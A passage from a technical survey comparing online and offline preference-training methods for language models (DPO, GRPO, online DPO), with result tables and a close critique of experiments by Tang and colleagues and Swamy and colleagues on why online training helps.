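The evidence is less consistent on how far apart the two responses' scores should be. He, Zhang and colleagues score responses from 0 to 9 and recommend pairs that differ by 2 or 3 points, with both scoring at least 8 where possible. The Apertus developers use the widest gap available, which averages 3.8 on a scale with a maximum of 4. They cite an earlier comparison in which this rule did best. Both methods choose a preferred response with a high score and differ mainly in the score of the rejected one.

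The source of the labels can matter as much as the source of the responses, because new responses are of little use if the labeler cannot rank them. He, Zhang and colleagues had a general language model and a specialized reward model score the same kind of data. Training on the language model's scores gave results 1.4 points better on average, although the language model had done worse on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that when a three-billion-parameter model was trained with online DPO, labels from a small fine-tuned language model gave much worse results than labels from a dedicated reward model of similar size.

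### Comparisons that also change the loss

The best-known studies from 2024 compared PPO with DPO, which differ in both their losses and the responses they learn from. Xu, Fu and colleagues tested the two methods on dialogue and programming and favored PPO. Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of data quality. According to Li and Khashabi, PPO's advantage in that study was largest on grade-school math, and the two methods performed similarly on general knowledge. This pattern led Li and Khashabi to compare tasks while keeping the loss fixed. Their math and coding results agree with the pattern.

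Two other studies from that year focused on the samples used for training. Tajwar and colleagues favored training on the model's own responses and using losses that lower the probability of bad ones. Later results from Sun and colleagues on Zephyr and Phi-2 show that a model's own responses are not always the better choice. In the other study, Guo and colleagues used different label sources for the online and offline runs, whereas later studies use one scorer for both. Hu and colleagues cite Xu, Tajwar and Guo as evidence that online training may often do better, but argue that offline methods are still worth developing.

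A newer comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), shows how much the choice of online loss matters. It trains Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The preference pairs come from the model's own attempts at the training problems, while supervised fine-tuning uses correct reference solutions. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are three variants of GRPO.

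| Method | Type | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 19.6% | 31.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Offline | 34.0% | 54.4% |
| DPO | Offline | 34.0% | 49.1% |
| SGRPO | Online | 32.5% | 58.0% |
| GSPO | Online | 19.9% | 39.6% |
| CISPO | Online | 0.2% | 5.2% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, which Li presents as the gap between online and offline training. But SGRPO beat supervised fine-tuning, the best offline method, by only 3.6 points, and the other two online methods did worse than DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO was slightly behind DPO. Li did not run online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters. The offline methods ranked in much the same order at 3 billion parameters as at 1.5 billion, but in a very different order at 7 billion. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy, ranked last among them at 1.5 billion and first at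 7 billion.

The gap also depends heavily on the test. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five of the methods finish within 0.54 points of each other, and SGRPO comes fourth. Li argues that much of the difference on GSM8K comes from producing answers in the expected format. For example, before training, the three-billion-parameter model scores 10.7 percent under strict answer matching and 62.9 percent when the grader accepts other formats.

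Lanchantin and colleagues test the loss more cleanly by comparing online DPO with GRPO, since both learn from the current policy's responses. The two score within a point of each other on all three math benchmarks. On chat, online DPO scores 7.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, and GRPO scores 3.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. In further math tests, neither combining the two losses nor pairing every correct response with every incorrect one made a substantial difference. On these math tasks, choosing online or offline responses mattered more than choosing between the two online losses.

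### How the gap varies by task

The next table lists the comparisons. Gaps are in percentage points and are positive when the online run, or the run on the model's own responses, did better. "Own, current" means the policy being trained generated the responses during training or at the start of the latest round. "Own, initial" means the model generated them before training.

| Comparison and model | Offline responses | Online responses | Labels from | Held equal | Test | Gap |
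|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Own, initial | Own, current | Answer checker | Loss, prompts | Math500 | +5.0 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Own, initial | Own, current | Reward model | Loss, prompts, reference policy | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | +29.9 |
| *CroCo*, EuroLLM-9B | Own, initial | Own, current | Reward model | Labeler | Danish tasks | about −0.6 |
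| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, first round | Other models | Own, current | PairRM | Loss, labeler | AlpacaEval 2 | +6.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, first round | Other models | Own, current | PairRM | Loss, labeler | AlpacaEval 2 | −7.1 |
| Li and Khashabi, Llama-3.1-8B | Other models | Own, initial | Reward model | Loss, labeler, number of pairs | Math and coding prompts | +5.7 and +7.0 |
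| Li and Khashabi, Llama-3.1-8B | Other models | Own, initial | Reward model | Loss, labeler, number of pairs | Writing and recommendation prompts | −2.9 and −3.3 |
| He, Zhang and colleagues, Tulu-3-8B | Other models | Own, initial | Language model | Loss, number of pairs | Average of six benchmarks | about −1.2 |
| Xu, Turki and colleagues, 8B | Other models | Own, current | Language models | Prompts | AlpacaEval, Llama-3.3-70B as judge | −11.3 |
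| Xu, Turki and colleagues, 70B | Other models | Own, current | Language models | Prompts | Chat benchmarks | −15.3 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SGRPO against DPO | Own, initial | Own, current | Answer checker | Starting model, problems | GSM8K | +8.9 |

Training on the model's own or current responses gives higher math scores in most of these studies, usually by 3 to 9 points. The exceptions are the smallest model in Li's study and the harder MATH problems, where the gap disappears. The two coding results are less consistent, with a clear advantage in Li and Khashabi's test and little difference in the Apertus averages.

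For chat, which method works better depends largely on where the offline responses come from. Online DPO does much better than repeated training on the initial model's responses. It can do much worse than offline DPO trained on responses from much stronger models, although Llama-3-8B did better with its own. The choice therefore depends on whether a developer has access to good outside responses, and the mixed results suggest using both methods when the budget allows.

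None of the studies controls for everything that could affect the result. Online runs usually require more computation and often more labels, while offline datasets may contain responses from stronger models. Developers also tune some methods more thoroughly than others. The largest model in the table has 70 billion parameters and most have 8 billion or fewer, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

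### What the results can say about the theorems

The equivalence theorems assume that two-stage RLHF and DPO learn from the same comparisons. In these studies, the online runs receive scores for new responses that the offline runs never see. The reward models and judges that produce these scores also labeled the offline pairs, so they did not learn their preferences from those pairs. If we treat the scorer as the source of true preferences, its scores for new responses are fresh data, and the data processing inequality does not limit how much information they can add.

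A large advantage for online training is therefore compatible with the equivalence theorems. Li interprets SGRPO's lead over DPO as partly contradicting a separate result that GRPO and DPO are equivalent, but the SGRPO and DPO runs also learned from different responses. Lanchantin and colleagues' study provides a fairer comparison of the losses, and in it GRPO and online DPO had similar math results.

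Testing Song and colleagues' separation theorem also requires a different experiment, in which DPO and the reward model learn from the same offline data. An outside reward model adds information from its own training data, so better results with such a model cannot show that RLHF needs less coverage than DPO.

The results bear more directly on the theory of fresh labels. Semi-online DPO's success fits Kim and colleagues' analysis, in which a policy that changes only between batches can still provide better data. The protein experiment, which used equal labeling budgets, fits too, but its offline scores hardly improve between 100 and 1,000 calls. In the theory, more offline labels still reduce the error, but more slowly. The nearly flat scores suggest that something else also limits offline training there, such as the optimizer or what the model can represent.

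Sun and colleagues' result for Zephyr matches another part of the theory, which requires the first batch to cover good responses well enough to learn from. Responses from other models can provide that coverage when the starting policy does not. But the experiment did not measure coverage, and the better quality of the outside responses could also explain the result.

None of these training methods chooses responses for how informative their labels would be, so the studies cannot test whether deliberate exploration helps. In the math runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, ordinary sampling provides no training signal when the sampled answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, which happens for roughly half of the problems in each batch. DPO skips these problems, and GRPO gets no signal from them because every answer has the same score. Both methods can improve the model on problems it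 sometimes solves, but a problem it never solves contributes nothing until a correct answer appears.

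## Experiments that test why online training does better

In two studies, online training did better than offline training even though its reward model was trained on the same comparisons that the offline method used. This rules out extra information as the reason. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, conclude that sampling from the current policy is essential. Swamy and colleagues argue that these samples add no information and that the benefit comes from the reward model.

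### Online and offline training at equal distances from the start

Tang and colleagues used four public preference datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model and treated its judgments as correct. They used this model to relabel every pair, then trained both methods on the new labels.

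The offline runs trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on these pairs. The online runs first trained a preference model of the same size on the pairs, then used it to label new responses from the current policy. Both used the IPO loss. The golden model then compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed policy that had learned online from golden labels. This comparison used 2,048 training prompts, so it does not measure how well the policies handle new prompts.

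Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal reverse KL from the starting model. Under both methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarization and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs, so uneven tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

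However, the two methods did not have matching model classes. The preference model takes both responses as input, so it can represent preferences that could not come from giving each response a single reward. A policy's implicit reward cannot represent these preferences, so the equivalence theorems do not apply.

### The same data in a different order

Online training might do better because the policy changes as it trains and so produces a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but the policy trained on shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline data. Chatbot Arena was a possible exception, where the policy trained on shuffled pairs came much closer to the online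 result. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance on any dataset they report.

The shuffled run had the same responses and labels as the online run, so a lack of information cannot explain why it did worse. The order would not have mattered if both runs had exactly minimized the average loss over all the pairs, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. An online run ends with pairs that resemble its final policy's responses, while a shuffled run keeps fitting pairs from every stage. A policy that cannot fit all of them must fit some less accurately, and Shi and colleagues' identity for J implies that errors on the policy's own responses are the ones that matter.

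Results for larger policies are consistent with this explanation. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled data came closer to matching online training on two of three datasets. Ordinary offline training also narrowed the gap, but much more slowly. They used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies, so size was not the only change.

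Tang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a loss that only fine-tunes the policy on the preferred response in each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of three datasets, but training on shuffled online data did about as well as online training. The harm from shuffling may therefore depend on using a loss, such as IPO or DPO, that also lowers the probability of rejected responses.

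### Better responses and better classifiers

Offline training may also do worse because its datasets contain poor responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the starting model.

Tang and colleagues present this as a failure of the theory, which they take to predict that offline training should improve on the policy that wrote the data. But the IPO objective also penalizes distance from the starting model, so the optimum can be worse than the data if the policy that wrote the data is far from that model. These pairs also rarely contain the kinds of response that the starting model writes, so the test changed coverage as well as quality. Tang and colleagues themselves suspect that missing coverage caused the failure.

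A further test supports this. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from the online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairs with one response from the online policy after 800 steps and one after 4,000. The original pairs, whose responses had been used to fine-tune the starting model, were also hard to beat. Closeness to the starting model mattered more than response quality or the contrast within a pair.

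Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline policies do worse because they classify preference pairs less accurately than preference models do. The preference models reached 70 to 90 percent accuracy on their training pairs, while the implicit rewards of offline policies peaked at about 70 percent. But the online policies scored below 50 percent on the same pairs and produced better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. A policy can therefore learn to produce better responses without learning to rank the recorded ones.

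None of the policies ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. The optimal policy would rank such pairs correctly if the golden preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. All the runs were probably far from the exact optimum that the equivalence theorems assume.

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is fundamental, but they do not think offline losses must do worse. A developer who keeps replacing the dataset with new samples from the current policy is in effect training online.

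### A comparison with the same DPO loss

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR summaries, using DPO for both the online and offline runs. The policies and the reward models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same 92,900 human comparisons. The online runs trained on the best and worst of 25 new summaries of each post, as ranked by the reward model. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 held-out posts. The table shows average win rates over three training runs.

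| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, second pass over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the starting model took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO, and its win rate was about 6 points higher at both model sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, online DPO from the offline model also beat a second offline pass by 7.1 points. A win rate near 50 percent, measured on 600 posts in a single run, has a standard error of about 2 points. The main gaps are therefore probably real, but the difference between the two online runs at 2.8 billion parameters may be noise.

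These runs are less online than those of Tang and colleagues. Swamy and colleagues collected all the samples before each stage of training and did not update them as the policy changed. The 6-point gain therefore cannot come from continually updating the samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* treats data prepared in a similar way as part of ordinary DPO training.

### Five rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations before proposing their own. They reject the first, that new samples are valuable in themselves, using the data processing inequality rather than an experiment.

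The second explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference. Swamy and colleagues accept that regularization contributes to the gap but deny that it explains all of it. They cite Song and colleagues' finding that a reverse KL penalty does not close the whole gap, and SimPO's good results without a reference policy. They add that their own online and offline runs used the same form of regularization. This last point is weak, because the same log-ratio terms act on different responses. They restrain the responses a policy actually writes when applied to its own samples, but may not do so when applied to recorded pairs.

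The third explanation is that online training poses an easier optimization problem. Swamy and colleagues tested whether redundant samples help a learner with limited computing power. They nearly tripled the online training set by adding posts from the fine-tuning data, and used the same reward model to label the pairs. The win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 percent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 percent for the larger one.

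This shows that adding more redundant samples helps little, but the original batch may still have helped, since its effect could already have leveled off. Swamy and colleagues also argue that optimization is equally imperfect in both kinds of run because the loss is the same. But the shuffling experiment shows that the same optimizer can do better on some data than on others.

Another of their results suggests that offline optimization is incomplete. In an earlier version of the study, they scored each policy by how well it predicted the recorded choices, minus a reverse KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy's score, so the policy class contained a policy that scored better than the one offline DPO had found. This evidence is indirect because DPO's loss differs from this score.

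Fourth, a reward model might make better use of diverse data than a policy can. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with a narrower dataset, in which the starting model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the better one. Offline DPO on this dataset reached 56.8 percent. Online DPO reached 58.8 percent when trained from the starting model and 65.2 percent when trained from the offline DPO model. Since online training still added 8.4 points to the offline model's result, they conclude that diverse data do not explain the gap.

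When the offline pairs also came from the starting model, the advantage of online DPO trained from that model fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that responses close to the starting model work best. But the labels changed too, and GPT-4o both labeled the pairs and judged the results, which may have helped offline DPO. The test also didn't include a second offline pass to compare with the 65.2 percent.

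### How accurate the reward models were

The fifth explanation is that separate reward models generalize better than implicit rewards. Swamy and colleagues do not reject it. They compared three kinds of reward by the likelihood each assigned to held-out human choices, where giving both options equal probability would score 0.5.

| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
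| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy log-probability, trained without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

These numbers measure confidence as well as correct ranking. A reward that ranked every pair correctly but always by a margin of 0.1 would have a likelihood of only 0.525. Swamy and colleagues trained the separate reward models with a learning rate ten times DPO's, which could have produced larger margins.

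A second test, which depends only on ranking, used each reward to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, and GPT-4o judged the picks. With enough summaries, the separate reward model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst, whether the summaries came from the starting models or the DPO models. The reward model therefore seems to rank new summaries better, but this test doesn't show why.

Swamy and colleagues argue that online training does better because the reward is simpler than the policy and so easier to learn from limited data. In support, they found that reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at choosing summaries, while larger policies wrote better ones. This shows that a small reward model is enough for this dataset. But larger policies also start out writing better summaries, so the result doesn't show how large a policy must be to express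 what the reward model has learned.

The route-finding test by Razin and colleagues challenges part of this argument. In that test, an implicit reward learned to recognize correct routes even though its policy could not generate any.

### Two tasks where the gap nearly disappears

If simpler rewards explain the gap, online DPO should lose its advantage when judging a response is about as hard as generating one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

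In the first test, the model wrote two-word summaries. A policy that makes a single choice can be calculated directly from the reward of each option, so with very short responses, learning the policy should be little harder than learning the reward. GPT-4o wrote and labeled the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results. The win rate was 6.3 percent before preference training, 21.9 percent after offline DPO and 23.2 percent after a further round of online DPO.

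In the second test, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. The reward model was not given the human summary, so it would have to infer that summary to predict the score perfectly, and a model that could infer it could also write it. Offline DPO scored 0.354. Adding an online round gave 0.352, and adding a second offline pass instead gave 0.358.

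Both results match the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. Short responses leave fewer possibilities for the data to cover and fewer chances for errors to spread to new wording. Short responses also make sampling less useful, because the samples are more often identical and DPO learns nothing from a pair of identical responses. Suppose a model chooses between two summaries with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates such differences, so the likelier summary would appear 98.3 percent of the time. All 25 samples would then be identical for about 65 percent of prompts. If a longer summary involved 30 independent choices like this, all 25 samples would match less than three times in a million.

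The source of the offline pairs also changed. In the two-word test, they came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Pythia, so offline DPO could learn from summaries that Pythia would rarely write. Online DPO had only Pythia's own summaries to learn from.

In the ROUGE-L test, offline DPO already had the advantages that online DPO had in the main experiment. Its pairs were the best and worst of 25 summaries from the starting model, as ranked by the true metric. The further online round could add only newer samples with less accurate labels. The experiment with GPT-4o labels partly addresses this objection, because online DPO still helped after offline training on the model's own samples. But those offline pairs were two ordinary samples, rather than the best and worst of 25.

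The ROUGE-L reward may also have been too hard to learn. If the reward model cannot predict which words the human used, its labels on new samples will be poor, and online training should fail under almost any explanation of why it does better elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues do not report the reward model's accuracy on this task. Neither test included online DPO from the starting model, although that method had shown a clear gain in the main experiment.

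A stronger test would keep the response length, the source of the pairs and the number of samples fixed, and change only how hard the task is to judge.

### What else differed in the main experiment

The setup of Swamy and colleagues only approximates the premises of the equivalence theorems, because a reward model with its own output layer need not represent the same set of rewards as the policy class. The reward model and the policy could therefore learn different rewards from the same comparisons, even with perfect optimization. This could explain why the separate reward model ranked new summaries better.

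Choosing the best and worst of 25 samples could explain another part of the gap. If reward scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 25 would average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of two random samples. Online DPO therefore learned from unusually good responses and from pairs with unusually large differences in reward. The benefit might come from this selection, which a reward model makes possible, rather than from the reward's simplicity. Training on random pairs labeled by the same reward model would separate these two explanations.

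The online runs that started from the offline DPO model also used that model as their reference, while the second offline pass kept the original reference. The online runs were therefore freer to move away from the original model. Changing the reference can help even without new samples. *sDPO* (2024) compares three reference models for DPO on a fixed dataset. An already aligned 7-billion-parameter model worked better as the reference than both the usual starting model and a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model. The method in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) updates the reference during training, either by gradually blending in the current policy or by switching to it at fixed intervals. A second offline pass with an updated reference would have been a fairer control for the 7.1-point gap.

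This change cannot explain the 6.4-point gap for online DPO from the original model, because that run and the offline run had the same reference model. However, Swamy and colleagues multiplied the token scores by ten in the online loss, to match the sampling temperature of 0.1, and describe no such step for offline DPO. With this scaling, a given change in the original scores shifts the log-odds between two tokens ten times as much, so β = 0.05 may not have imposed the same penalty in both runs.

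Every policy was evaluated at a temperature of 0.01, which almost always selects the most likely token. The online runs trained on similarly predictable samples, while the offline runs trained on human-labeled summaries from a variety of policies. Some of the online advantage could come from training on samples that more closely match the outputs being evaluated.

### Whether judging is usually easier than generating

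The hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues applies only where judging is easier than generating, and later evidence suggests that this is not always the case. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which models were consistently better at judging facts than at generating them only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites an earlier study that found no such gap for the Qwen-2 model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and another in which models appeared to be better at generating than at judging.

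If the hypothesis is right, online training with imputed labels should help less on the tasks without a gap. *The Future of Facts* measures the gap but does not test this prediction.

### How far the two studies conflict

In explaining why the performance gap is surprising, Tang and colleagues themselves point out that the online and offline methods start with the same information. Swamy and colleagues describe them as concluding that new samples provide new information. But Tang and colleagues' experiments support only the claim that new samples improve training, which is consistent with the data processing inequality.

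Later work suggests how sampling could help in this way. He et al. show that as online DPO draws more samples, its implicit objective approaches that of RLHF, because the objective comes to include every response the policy can write. More sampling does not remove the reward model's errors. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld et al. (2026) find that online reinforcement learning tends to reach the policies closest in KL to the original model among those that solve a new task. They compare it with supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

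The studies disagree about what the reward model can explain. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs had the same labels, from the same learned preference model, as the online run. If learning a simple reward were enough, offline training on those pairs should have worked about as well, but on most datasets it did not. Swamy and colleagues could reply that training on shuffled pairs is a poor way to find the best policy for that reward. But then sampling from the current policy would help with optimization, which Swamy and colleagues' experiment with additional posts was meant to rule out.

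Continual sampling cannot be the whole explanation either, since Swamy and colleagues found a gap without it. Their results suggest that much of the gap comes from training on the starting model's responses, and the selection of extreme pairs may account for some of the rest. Neither study trained a policy on the original pairs relabeled by the learned reward model, which would have shown how much that model helps without new samples.
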